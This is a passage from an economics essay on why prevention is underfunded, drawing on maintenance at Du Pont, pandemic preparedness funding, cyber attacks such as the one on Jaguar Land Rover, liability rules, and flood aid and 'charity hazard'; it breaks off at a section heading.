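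The paper's best evidence comes from the chemicals company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were busy with breakdowns that planned maintenance would have prevented. A team modelled the problem and turned the model into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw costs rise before they fell. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had joined the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

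BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers accepted because the game had prepared them for it. The time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. One team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery burning off butane, and when it did so, with $5,000 and two weeks' work, it saved $1.5 million a year.

The plants that joined early may already have had better managers, and Repenning and Sterman took some of the Lima figures from the refinery's own staff. But Du Pont also shows how a programme's success can undermine it. One member of the team predicted that "as soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away". Company-wide cuts later reduced staff and limited the programme.

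### What voters reward

Pumps fail often enough for a company to compare plants, but governments deal with rarer disasters and answer to voters who see even less of the prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined US data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns to test whether the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more. The party gained votes from spending on disaster relief but not from spending on preparedness.

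They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. By that estimate, a president who turns down a $10 million programme allows $150 million of damage. The president can later win votes by sending relief to the victims. The $15 figure is an average for past programmes, so a government that increased spending many times over would probably get less per dollar. Governments also don't choose at random where to spend, so it is hard to be sure how much of a local swing in votes the money caused.

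Other researchers doubt that voters are so short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found more public support for preparedness than legislators usually assume. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino in which voters who opposed preparedness spending tended to lack information about its benefits. Having lived through a disaster made little difference.

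These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters want preparedness but don't know which politicians funded it. People know who sent them a relief cheque but may never hear of the drain that kept their street from flooding. If voters lack this information, telling them what a programme prevented could change their votes, which it couldn't do if they simply preferred relief. Legislators who underestimate support for preparedness would also underspend, even if voters rewarded it.

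### Panic and neglect

The gap between stated risk and spending is unusually well documented in pandemic preparedness. *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), which the High Level Independent Panel wrote for the G20 group of large economies, described Covid-19 as a painful reminder of what SARS, Ebola, MERS and H1N1 influenza had already made clear. In September 2019, a few months before Covid-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), had warned that the world was not ready for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic.

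Funding rose after each outbreak and then fell, a pattern that people in the field call the cycle of panic and neglect. In the United States, Congress paid for much of its response to H1N1 in 2009 and to Ebola in 2014 with one-off emergency bills. Under baseline budgeting, this money is never included in the base for later years, so it ends without anyone having to vote for a cut.

An outbreak could justify governments raising their estimate of the risk and spending more on preparedness, but a few quiet years don't justify cutting that spending so quickly. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 2%, five years will pass without one about 90% of the time, so five quiet years are almost no evidence that the risk has fallen. Lack of credit for prevention explains the cuts better, although governments short of money would make them too.

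### Need, pledge and payment

The 2021 panel estimated that the world needed at least an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for prevention and preparedness, or $75 billion over five years. According to a summary by the charity Future Care Capital, this would at least double existing spending. The panel wanted $10 billion a year to go through a new fund and $5 billion to go to existing institutions such as WHO.

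Governments created the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in September 2022 to make grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It opened with $1.4 billion in pledges (Devex, *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*), when campaigners put the need at $10.5 billion. In 2024 it tried to raise another $2 billion. The United States offered $667 million and Germany $54 million (Reuters, *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany*, 2024), but the total was still only $982 million after a pledging event in Brazil later that year (Devex, *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*).

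The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) makes it possible to follow the money from promise to use. Each amount below the first row is a total for the fund's first three years or so, up to 30 June 2025:

| Stage | Amount | Share of one year's need |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by the new fund each year | $10 billion | 100% |
| Pledged or signed | $2.67 billion | 27% |
| Signed | $2.25 billion | 23% |
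| Paid in | $1.73 billion | 17% |
| Approved for projects, fees and administration | $0.93 billion | 9% |
| Passed on by the fund | $0.29 billion | 3% |

Contributors had paid in about $0.6 billion a year, or 6% of what the panel asked for. The United States had pledged $1,117 million and paid $700 million. The remaining $417 million was the only pledged money not yet covered by a signed agreement. A government can take credit for a pledge the day it makes one, and few voters will check whether it paid.

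Donors were only part of the problem. In June 2025 the fund held $1.6 billion, including $975 million it had not yet committed. It had earned $169 million by investing its cash, more than half as much as it had passed on. Yet in the first two funding rounds, countries asked for about eight times the money on offer, according to the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025). A fund that pays for projects over several years has to hold some money back, and a third round brought total grants to $1.4 billion by early 2026. Still, it is harder to persuade donors to give more when most of their last contribution is unspent.

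The Pandemic Fund (2026) says its $1.4 billion in grants "unlocked" another $10.1 billion, including $4.0 billion from the recipient countries' budgets. Some of the countries and lenders that provided this money would probably have spent part of it anyway, so $10.1 billion is an upper limit on the extra spending the grants brought about.

### Commitments and cuts in 2025 and 2026

WHO's member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and what vaccines and treatments they would get in return. The member states couldn't settle the annex by May 2026 and gave themselves another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The African countries and the European Union had proposed rival systems, which differ on who would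 hold the data and when a company that uses it would have to share the benefits. In November 2026, member states were still aiming for May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. In the July draft, governments described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026). Cullinan (2026) reports that the final text cites a funding gap of $15 billion a year, the figure the G20 panel published in 2021. A civil society alliance welcomed the declaration but complained that it had few measurable or time-bound commitments. Almost every government has therefore endorsed a statement that the world is underprepared, but hardly any has pledged a sum of money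 with it.

Germany, the Pandemic Fund's third-largest contributor by money paid in, planned to cut funding for global health and crisis preparedness in 2027 while raising defence spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*). Total pledges to the fund also seem to have stalled, at about $3 billion from 28 contributors in both mid-2025 and mid-2026. Outbreaks have continued, and the alliance pointed to a fast-growing Ebola outbreak and to two mpox emergencies since 2022.

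Cuts in aid matter most in the poorest countries. In 2022, according to the G20 panel, low-income countries spent about $3.50 per person on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics, and 78% of that came from abroad. High-income countries spent $122 per person. A donor government gets even less credit for a laboratory abroad than for one at home, because the people the laboratory protects most directly can't vote for that government.

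Defence spending does not fit well with the theory that invisible benefits cause underfunding. The benefit of deterring an attack is also invisible, yet the G20 panel noted that governments are willing to spend heavily on defence. Armies have advantages that laboratories lack, such as a named enemy, large employers and a budget line that has existed for generations. The panel's proposal would draw on these established budgets, with richer countries putting 0.5% to 1% of their defence and security spending into biosecurity, outbreak surveillance and the rapid development of vaccines, tests and treatments.

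### What advance vaccine capacity is worth

Whether $15 billion a year is too little, or even worth spending, depends on how much pandemics cost. The G20 panel relied on the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan, who combined estimates of how often pandemics occur with the deaths, lost output and lost schooling they cause. They put the average loss at more than $700 billion a year. Glennerster was also a member of the panel, so their estimate is not independent of it. Spending $15 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut that loss by just over 2%.

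Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used their estimate to argue for building factories for vaccines and their ingredients before a pandemic starts. Such a factory would stand idle most of the time, but it would save months when a new virus appears, because a company that starts building only then will deliver its vaccines late.

The G20 panel cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, or about $230 billion a month over five years. If a pandemic of that size comes once in 50 years, ending it a month earlier saves roughly $4.6 billion a year on average. Factories that cost $10 billion a year to keep ready would have to shorten it by a little over two months to pay for themselves, before counting lives saved. The savings could be smaller, since some output would still be lost after everyone had a vaccine.

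A minister who paid for this would find it especially hard to get credit, because auditors and opponents could point to an empty factory every year for decades. The G20 panel suggests "live fire" exercises once or twice a year in each region, in which manufacturers produce goods that they can then sell. These would test the factories and give the minister something to show for the money.

### The insurance few firms bought

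In 2018 the insurance broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics, launched cover for businesses that lost income in an epidemic. Business-interruption policies usually pay only after physical damage, such as a fire, so this filled a gap. Very few firms had bought the new cover when Covid-19 arrived.

Pandemic insurance helps to separate the explanations for underfunding. A firm that buys cover and then suffers the loss receives a visible payment, so the benefit is far easier to credit than that of preventing an outbreak. If invisible benefits were the only reason for underfunding, pandemic cover should have sold better than pandemic prevention. Its failure to sell suggests that managers also thought a pandemic unlikely, found the price too high or expected someone else to bear the loss.

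Lack of credit could still have played some part. A finance chief who bought the cover in 2018 would have had to defend the premium in 2019, when it had paid out nothing. The G20 panel wants governments and insurers to expand business-interruption cover for pandemics, but that cover would face the same objection in every year without a pandemic.

### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

All these estimates assume that preparedness money buys protection, and Covid-19 gave reasons to doubt it. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their ability to deal with outbreaks, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both went on to have high death rates. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators reported in *The Lancet* that, across 177 countries, they had found no meaningful link between such scores and either infection rates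 or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better.

One reply is that the comparison was unfair, because countries with high scores tend to be rich, so they have older populations and are better at detecting Covid-19 deaths. In a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which don't depend on how many people a country tests. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores did have lower mortality.

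A second reply is that the scores measure the tools a country has but are a poor guide to whether its leaders will use them or its people will cooperate. If so, laboratories can still be useful, but the case for spending on them is weaker because each dollar will achieve less where trust is low. The scores also have problems as measurements, since the G20 panel points out that countries assess themselves in one of the main international systems and can opt out of another.

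This evidence doesn't show how much extra protection $15 billion a year would buy, because a score doesn't measure spending. Nobody knows the effectiveness of the spending, which is *a* in the Gordon-Loeb model. But the spending would break even if it reduced losses by only 2%, which it could do even if it worked much less well than hoped. The uncertainty is a better reason to measure results than to withhold the money.

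### Making prevention visible

A single year without a disaster is weak evidence that prevention worked, so organisations that want to credit prevention need to observe something that happens more often than the disaster.

Near misses are the obvious candidate for measuring prevention. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to send confidential reports of dangerous incidents to a system that NASA runs, and the regulator waives some penalties for those who do. The reports reveal hazards that have not yet caused a crash. But a good reporting system raises the number of near misses on record, so a manager who judges it by that number will punish honest reporting. At the firms Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers hid design faults from managers, and at one company they called the weekly progress review the "liars' club".

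Countries have the same incentive to keep quiet, because one that reports an outbreak early may lose trade and tourists while its neighbours benefit from the warning. The G20 panel proposes a fund to offset those losses. This would do more than publicity, because it would pay a government for a report that might otherwise lose it an election.

Outbreaks that stay small are the near misses of pandemic preparedness, and they are common enough to count. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one and complete its first response within another seven. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that 52% of the 31 outbreaks that projects tracked met the target, up from 14% in the previous report. That is only about 16 outbreaks, and easier outbreaks could account for some of the improvement. But the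 figure is based on what happened in real outbreaks, whereas the fund's statement that 71% of projects improved their ability to detect disease relies on the projects' own reports.

Stress tests reveal weaknesses before an outbreak does. The G20 panel wants a yearly exercise to test whether emergency money would reach countries in time. Passing a test earns credit only if failure was possible, and a government that expects embarrassment will ask for an easy test. Publishing the scenario and the results would make an easy test harder to hide.

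Audits can record whether an organisation did its prevention work, even if nobody can show what the work prevented. The panel proposes tracking every country's pandemic spending each year, as NATO does for defence spending, because nobody currently knows the total. But an audit helps only if someone acts on it. Equifax, for example, was breached two years after its auditors reported that it was slow to patch its software.

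Du Pont used the most convincing method, comparing plants that had changed their maintenance with similar plants that hadn't. A year with few breakdowns at one plant proves little, but data from thousands of pumps across dozens of plants can reveal a difference within a couple of years. Health ministries could do the same by introducing better surveillance in some districts before others and comparing how quickly each detects an outbreak.

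## Cyber security and losses that fall on others

Du Pont had good reason to measure its maintenance because it paid for both the mechanics and the breakdowns. When a company's cyber security is breached, its customers and suppliers often bear part of the loss. Even if the company could measure exactly what its prevention achieves, it would have no financial reason to count this external loss.

### How much an external loss changes the best spending

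In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include external losses.

The firm in the example has a 97% chance of a breach that would cost it $4.5 million, and spending $100,000 halves that chance. It minimises its own expected costs by spending about $561,000. If the breach would also cost outsiders $4.5 million, the spending that minimises the combined expected cost is (√(2 × *avL*) − 1)/*a*, or about $834,000. The firm spends about two-thirds of that, which raises the combined expected cost by about $113,000. Doubling the loss raises the best spending by only about half, because the first $561,000 already removes 85% of the risk.

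External losses matter more when controls are expensive. If halving the chance costs $5 million, the first dollar spent saves the firm 87 cents, so the firm should spend nothing. But that dollar saves the firm and others $1.75 combined, and the best level of spending for all of them together is about $1.6 million.

### When protection depends on the neighbours

Other firms' actions can also make a firm's own protection less valuable. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with the example of airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag reached the flight through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still in danger from airlines that don't.

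Suppose two firms have connected networks. Each has a 20% chance of a breach through its own systems, and any breach at one spreads to the other. A breach costs each firm it reaches 1,000, and a second breach adds no further damage. For 180, a firm can remove the risk from its own systems, but not the risk of infection from the other firm. Its average cost then depends on what both firms do:

| | Other firm protects itself | Other firm doesn't |
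|---|---|---|
| This firm protects itself | 180 | 380 |
| This firm doesn't | 200 | 360 |

If the other firm protects itself, protection saves 200 and costs 180, so it is worth buying. If the other firm doesn't, protection saves only 160, less than it costs, because a fifth of the time the infection would have arrived from the other firm anyway. So whether both firms are protected or neither is, neither gains by changing alone. Two unprotected firms each lose 360 on average, twice the 180 each would pay if both protected themselves.

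The firms can escape this trap without sacrifice if each is confident that the other will protect itself. If protection costs 250, confidence isn't enough, because even with a protected neighbour a firm would do better to go without and accept an expected loss of 200. Both would still be better off if a rule or contract forced them both to pay, since 250 is less than the 360 each can expect to lose when neither is protected.

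With more firms, some can lead the rest to protect themselves. Suppose ten firms share a network and protection costs each firm 100. Each unprotected neighbour cuts the value of protection by a fifth, so protection is worth 200 to a firm with no unprotected neighbours, 102 with three, 82 with four and only 27 if none of the others protects. Once six firms commit to protection, each of the other four has at most three unprotected neighbours and gains by joining them. After that, all ten want to stay protected.

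Kunreuther and Heal discuss several ways to get firms to protect themselves. In the two-firm example, a fine of just over 20 for being unprotected would make protection the better choice whatever the other firm did. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but the government would have to pay it to both firms, whereas neither firm would end up paying the fine. Making each firm liable for the damage it spreads would work too if courts could trace the damage, though investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag. A trade association could refuse to let its members deal with unprotected firms, and a large customer could do the same to its suppliers.

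Firms can also escape the trap in a way that this version of the model omits. The Israeli airline El Al screened bags transferred from other airlines, and a company can similarly restrict what its partners' systems may reach. If that cut the chance of infection from 20% to 5%, protection would be worth 190 even next to an unprotected neighbour, and the trap would disappear. Kunreuther and Heal's paper is theoretical, and they left the question of why some organisations invest in security and others don't to future research. The trap in the two-firm example exists only when protection costs between 160 and 200, and it isn't clear how many real companies fall in such a range.

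### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The obvious remedy for an external loss is to make the firm that caused it pay, but this works less well if the firm doesn't have enough money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

Suppose a small software supplier has assets of $6 million. Each year there is a 4% chance that criminals will use its product to break into its customers' systems and do $100 million of damage. A control costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%, which would save the customers $3 million a year on average. Even if the supplier is liable for every dollar, it can lose only $6 million. The control would therefore save the supplier an average of 3% of $6 million, or $180,000 a year, which is less than the control costs, so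 the supplier doesn't buy it.

A negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took too little care, gives a stronger incentive. If a court would regard the control as sufficient care, buying it removes the supplier's liability altogether. That is worth 4% of $6 million, or $240,000, so the supplier buys it. A supplier with $2 million would save only $80,000, so it would still not buy the control.

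Firms like these also have little reason to buy liability insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses he could never have paid. Shavell showed that firms can become less careful if governments make the insurance compulsory. An insurer that can check how careful a firm is will charge careless firms more, but if it can't, the insured firm has even less reason to take care than when it risked its own assets.

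Governments could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, pointed out that this may keep out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. In the example, the expected damage after buying the control is $1 million a year. A $6 million supplier with a valuable enough product might be able to cover that, although it could never pay $100 million at once.

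### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, shows how a real loss can be divided. JLR shut down its computer systems after hackers got in at the end of August, and its factories stopped for about five weeks, until a limited restart began on 8 October.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit that assesses the cost of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 UK organisations. JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones, and they lost orders when its production lines stopped. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, the Centre expected JLR to bear more than half of the total.

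| Who | What they lost or took on |
|---|---|
| JLR | More than half of the £1.9 billion |
| Suppliers, dealers and logistics firms | Most of the remainder, through lost output and sales |
| Suppliers' staff | Reduced pay and, in some cases, their jobs |
| UK government | The risk that JLR would not repay a £1.5 billion loan |

The £1.9 billion is a model's estimate, and Sharecast News (2025) notes that the insurance industry funds the Centre. The estimate is probably too high. The Centre assumed that production would recover steadily until early January 2026, but JLR (2025) reported on 14 November that production was back to normal. The Centre put JLR's losses at £108 million for each week of halted production, so a steady recovery that ended in mid-November would cut JLR's share of the estimate by roughly £400 million. The estimate of suppliers' losses would also fall, because it uses the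 same production assumptions. The £1.9 billion excludes JLR's overseas operations and its foreign suppliers.

JLR's accounts allow a partial check. For July to September 2025, it reported £196 million of costs from the attack. Dyson (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports that JLR also attributed £237 million of lost profit to lower sales caused by the attack, which brings the total to £433 million. JLR (2026) blamed the attack, US tariffs, weaker sales in China and the planned end of its old Jaguar models for a loss of £310 million before tax and exceptional items in the next quarter.

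Similar caution applies to job losses at JLR itself. The News International's *Jaguar Land Rover confirms job cuts* (2026) linked a voluntary redundancy plan to the attack, but also cited a report in The Times that up to 4,000 jobs could be cut because of tariffs and falling sales.

Outsiders lost somewhat less than a pound for every pound that JLR lost, which is close to the equal split in the Gordon-Loeb example. External losses could therefore explain some underspending by JLR, but the company still had hundreds of millions of pounds of its own at stake. It isn't known whether JLR underspent at all. The Cyber Monitoring Centre noted that fewer technical details had emerged than usual, and without them nobody outside JLR can say which control would have stopped the attack or what it would have cost. The attackers' identity is also in doubt, because a loose group of cyber criminals claimed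 responsibility but investigators now suspect Russian hackers, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

JLR also reportedly had no cyber insurance. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover facing costs of "millions per week" following cyberattack* gives two conflicting accounts from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times. One said JLR was still negotiating with the broker Lockton when the attack came, and the other said it had declined cyber cover. JLR refused to comment. If it was uninsured, it had more reason to prevent an attack, because it would bear all of its own losses. Insurance would have done little for most suppliers, since a typical policy pays the company that bought it.

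In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), JLR promised to clear a backlog of supplier payments that had built up while its systems were down. It also offered some suppliers cash up front, according to Martin's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group*. Early payment keeps a supplier solvent, but it doesn't replace the profit lost on parts that JLR didn't order.

The government agreed to underwrite a £1.5 billion loan so that Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) could support its suppliers (Ropes & Gray's *insure or secure should all businesses have cyber insurance*). That put taxpayers at risk for a loss that neither they nor the suppliers could have prevented. It could also weaken prevention if other companies came to expect the same help. Jamie MacColl of the defence think tank RUSI thought a repeat would be unusual because JLR's supply chain includes voters in so many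 constituencies (RUSI's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025)).

JLR was far from judgment proof. JLR (2026) reported a profit of £109 million before tax and exceptional items for the quarter to June 2026, and £5.9 billion in cash and available credit. A rule that made it pay for its suppliers' losses would therefore have raised the amount that was in its own interest to spend on security. The same rule would barely raise that amount for a company with £6 million.

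### Who pays to fix shared software

The gap between the losses a company could prevent and those it would bear itself can be much wider when many organisations use its software. In September 2025 an attack on MUSE, a system that lets airlines share check-in desks, disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. Collins Aerospace supplies MUSE, and its parent company RTX said it expected no material effect on its finances. RTX also said the affected copies ran on customers' networks, so it isn't clear how much of the disruption Collins could have prevented.

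Companies also rely on free software that volunteers or small foundations maintain, such as the Apache Struts package that Equifax failed to patch. AI has made it much easier to find flaws in such software, but someone still has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

Suppose a company uses AI to search free software and reports 5,000 flaws to the maintainers, who have fixed only 200 a year later. Some of the other 4,800 may be minor, and attackers never use most known flaws. Even so, the bottleneck in this example would be fixing flaws.

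Fixing those 4,800 flaws would cost $9.6 million if each took two days at $1,000 a day. One attack cost JLR many times that in a single quarter. Deciding who should pay is harder. Suppose a fix costs $2,000 and would save each of 10,000 companies $50 a year. Together they would save $500,000 a year, but no company would gain by paying for the fix alone. A chief executive could order each of the four departments that shared a loss to contribute, but only governments have that kind of authority over these companies.

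A very large user can sometimes solve the problem by itself. A cloud company that runs the software on a million servers may save far more than $2,000, so it pays for the fix and everyone else benefits for free. Such funding helps popular software more than obscure packages that thousands of small firms depend on.

Making the company that finds the flaws pay to fix them would probably lead companies to report fewer. Its reports do create work for the maintainers, but the flaws were there already, and criminals with similar AI models might find them too. It would be cheaper for everyone if the finder sent a tested fix with each report, because it already understands the flaw and has the AI tools to fix it. Each user would still have to install the fix, and Equifax was breached through a flaw for which a fix was already available.

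### How much firms already bear

Large companies bear much of the damage from cyber attacks themselves, which is some evidence that external losses are not the main problem for them. The retailer Marks & Spencer said its 2025 attack cost it £324 million in lost profit for the half-year and £101.6 million in other costs, according to Dyson. It recovered £100 million from insurers, so it bore about three-quarters of the total. The Co-op, another retailer, expected its own attack to reduce its yearly profit by £120 million. The ISS-Corporate study of share prices found lasting damage to shareholder value after serious incidents. Large companies also spend heavily on security, with yearly budgets above $30 million at the biggest firms in the IANS data.

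An organisation can spend heavily on security and still spend less than the social optimum, as in the example with equal losses. A large budget shows only that the organisation's own losses are big enough to matter to it.

A more serious objection is that some private losses are not losses to society. Many shoppers who couldn't buy from Marks & Spencer's website will have bought the same things elsewhere, so its rivals gained some of what it lost. A retailer that spends money to avoid losing customers to a competitor could spend more than is best for society.

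Protection can even harm outsiders. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar alarm with a sign outside, which sends the burglar to another house. A company that looks well defended may likewise send criminals to a weaker one. Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of LoJack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so they have to fear it in every car. In high-crime areas, each additional device brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, but the person who installed it received less than a tenth of those benefits. Whether a company spends too little or too much for society's good therefore depends partly on what it buys. Fixing shared software helps everyone who uses it, while a defence that only makes the company a less tempting target mostly moves the attack elsewhere.

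### Liability, regulation and insurance conditions

Software makers have long used their licences to disclaim liability for most losses caused by flaws in their products. The US government's 2023 *National Cybersecurity Strategy* proposed making them liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, which is close to Shavell's negligence rule. Congress did not enact the proposal before the Biden administration left office.

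The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the maker liable for defects without proof of negligence. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but businesses can't claim for lost profits, so a parts supplier couldn't use it to recover profits lost because its biggest customer had stopped production.

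The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, regulates products before they cause harm. A company that sells software or connected devices in the EU will have to design them securely, provide security updates for a support period of normally at least five years, and report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are using. If it finds a flaw in a component it uses, it will also have to tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes. These rules put some of the cost of shared software on the businesses that profit from it, and largely exempt volunteers who don't sell their software.

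Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like liability, they are a weaker deterrent if the maker has only €2 million, but regulators can also take an unsafe product off the market, which works on poor firms as well as rich ones. The reporting duties apply from September 2026 and most of the others from December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the Act raises spending on prevention. It could lead small makers to withdraw useful products. Because it covers products, it wouldn't regulate the networks that a company like JLR uses to run its factories.

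Insurers can also demand better security as a condition of cover. After ransomware claims rose in 2020 and 2021, many insurers raised prices and asked for controls such as two-factor authentication. They have less power to do this when competing for customers. Dyson reports that cyber insurance prices fell in every quarter from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and that the 2025 attacks did not cost insurers enough to reverse this. Insurers also have little reason to demand controls that would protect only outsiders, because they don't pay for outsiders' losses.

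An insurer with many customers that depend on the same supplier has a reason to want that supplier to be secure. If it covers 50 companies that use one check-in system, it pays for a failure 50 times, much like Kunreuther and Heal's single insurer that covers every firm in a network. Insurance specialists told Dyson that insurers should worry most about failures at a single supplier. But if the supplier is not the insurer's customer, the insurer can only press the 50 companies to demand better security or buy from someone else.

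## Climate adaptation and the expectation of rescue

A family that builds on a floodplain may take few precautions if it expects the government to pay for repairs, much as companies might if they came to expect loan guarantees like JLR's. Liability doesn't change the family's decision, because the family already bears its own losses until the aid arrives. It does give a software supplier a reason to prevent its customers' losses, since the supplier can otherwise neglect security while its customers bear most of the loss.

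Researchers who study disasters call this kind of moral hazard "charity hazard".

### Why governments pay after saying they won't

The economist James Buchanan described the giver's side of the problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. His Samaritan gives money to a man who then chooses not to work. According to ProMarket, the man would start working if she stopped giving, but first she would have to watch him go hungry. She finds that harder than continuing to give, so he has no reason to change.

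With floods, the moves come in this order:

1. The government announces that it won't compensate towns that fail to protect themselves.
2. A town decides whether to spend $2 million on flood defences. There is a 50% chance that a flood will do $10 million of damage, and the defences would prevent all of it.
3. The flood comes, or it doesn't.
4. If the town has no defences and floods, the government decides whether to help.

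If a town believed the government's announcement that it wouldn't help, it would build the $2 million defences to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. But once the damage is done, refusing to help can't undo it, so a government that cares about the residents pays, say, 80% of the cost. The town foresees this, expects to lose only $1 million of its own money and doesn't build. Together, the town and the taxpayers lose $5 million on average instead of spending $2 million. The town would still build if it expected aid to cover less than 60% of the damage.

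Buchanan thought the Samaritan could escape the dilemma by helping only people who made an effort and accepting the short-term pain of refusing everyone else. He doubted that modern people had the courage to do this. Elected governments have a further reason to help regardless, since voters reward relief more than preparedness.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses floodplains to illustrate a more general point about policy. In its example, it is best for society if nobody builds on a particular floodplain, but once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth paying for. People would live elsewhere if they knew that the government would never build the levees. Because they know that it will, they build houses on the floodplain, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

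Suppose the families would gain 30 by living on the floodplain, floods would cost them 80, and levees would cost the government 50. Once the houses exist, the government is right to spend 50 to save 80. The families then get their 30 at no cost to themselves, and society is 20 worse off than if nobody had built. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in their example makes the best choice available at every step and isn't short-sighted. The problem is that everyone can predict what it will do.

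A single house would not justify a levee, so anyone who builds counting on one has to expect others to build there too. Rescue is therefore most likely when many people suffer the same loss at once, and a company whose warehouse floods alone can expect little help.

### Does aid make households careless?

Most of the evidence concerns insurance, not prevention. It can show whether people rely on aid, but it is only indirect evidence about precautions.

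Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, compared flood insurance purchases across the United States between 2000 and 2011 with payments from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Comparing the two directly would be misleading, because places with more insurance need less aid. Their earlier paper on Florida, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), addressed this problem by using differences in aid that came from politics. Governments give more aid in election years and to places that could swing the result, and neither should otherwise affect how much insurance a household buys.

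In the national study, grants to households reduced the average insurance cover bought the next year by $4,000 to $5,000. This drop is larger than the average flood grant of $2,984, but only about 3% of the average cover. Government loans had no consistent effect. Grants did not change how many people had insurance, probably because people who receive flood aid generally have to buy a policy. In Florida, cover fell where grants were large and rose where they were small. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who receive a small grant learn how little aid pays.

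Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021) measured expectations directly in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, using a 2010 survey of property owners near the Gulf Coast. They excluded anyone who might already have received aid, which left 548 households. Those who thought they had a reasonable chance of a grant for home repairs were 25% to 42% less likely to have flood insurance. This result depends heavily on the statistical method. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, two of the three researchers had found that people who expected aid were *more* likely to be insured. The new analysis found the opposite by relying on differences in expectations that came from local politics and past aid.

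Other studies point in different directions:

- In *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019), participants bought less flood insurance when the experimenters offered government compensation, whether it was certain or merely possible.
- Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal money for local clean-up and infrastructure lowered the share of households with flood insurance.
- *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found 5.2% more policies in a county the year after a federal payout.

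The rule that aid recipients must buy insurance could explain some of that last increase. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, Kousky (2016) pointed out that researchers had usually attributed such increases to people learning from the disaster.

Only a few studies look at precautions themselves. Landry and colleagues cite one that found New York homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their houses above flood level. In a German study, expecting aid was associated with fewer precautions among some tenants but more among homeowners.

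### What people think they will get

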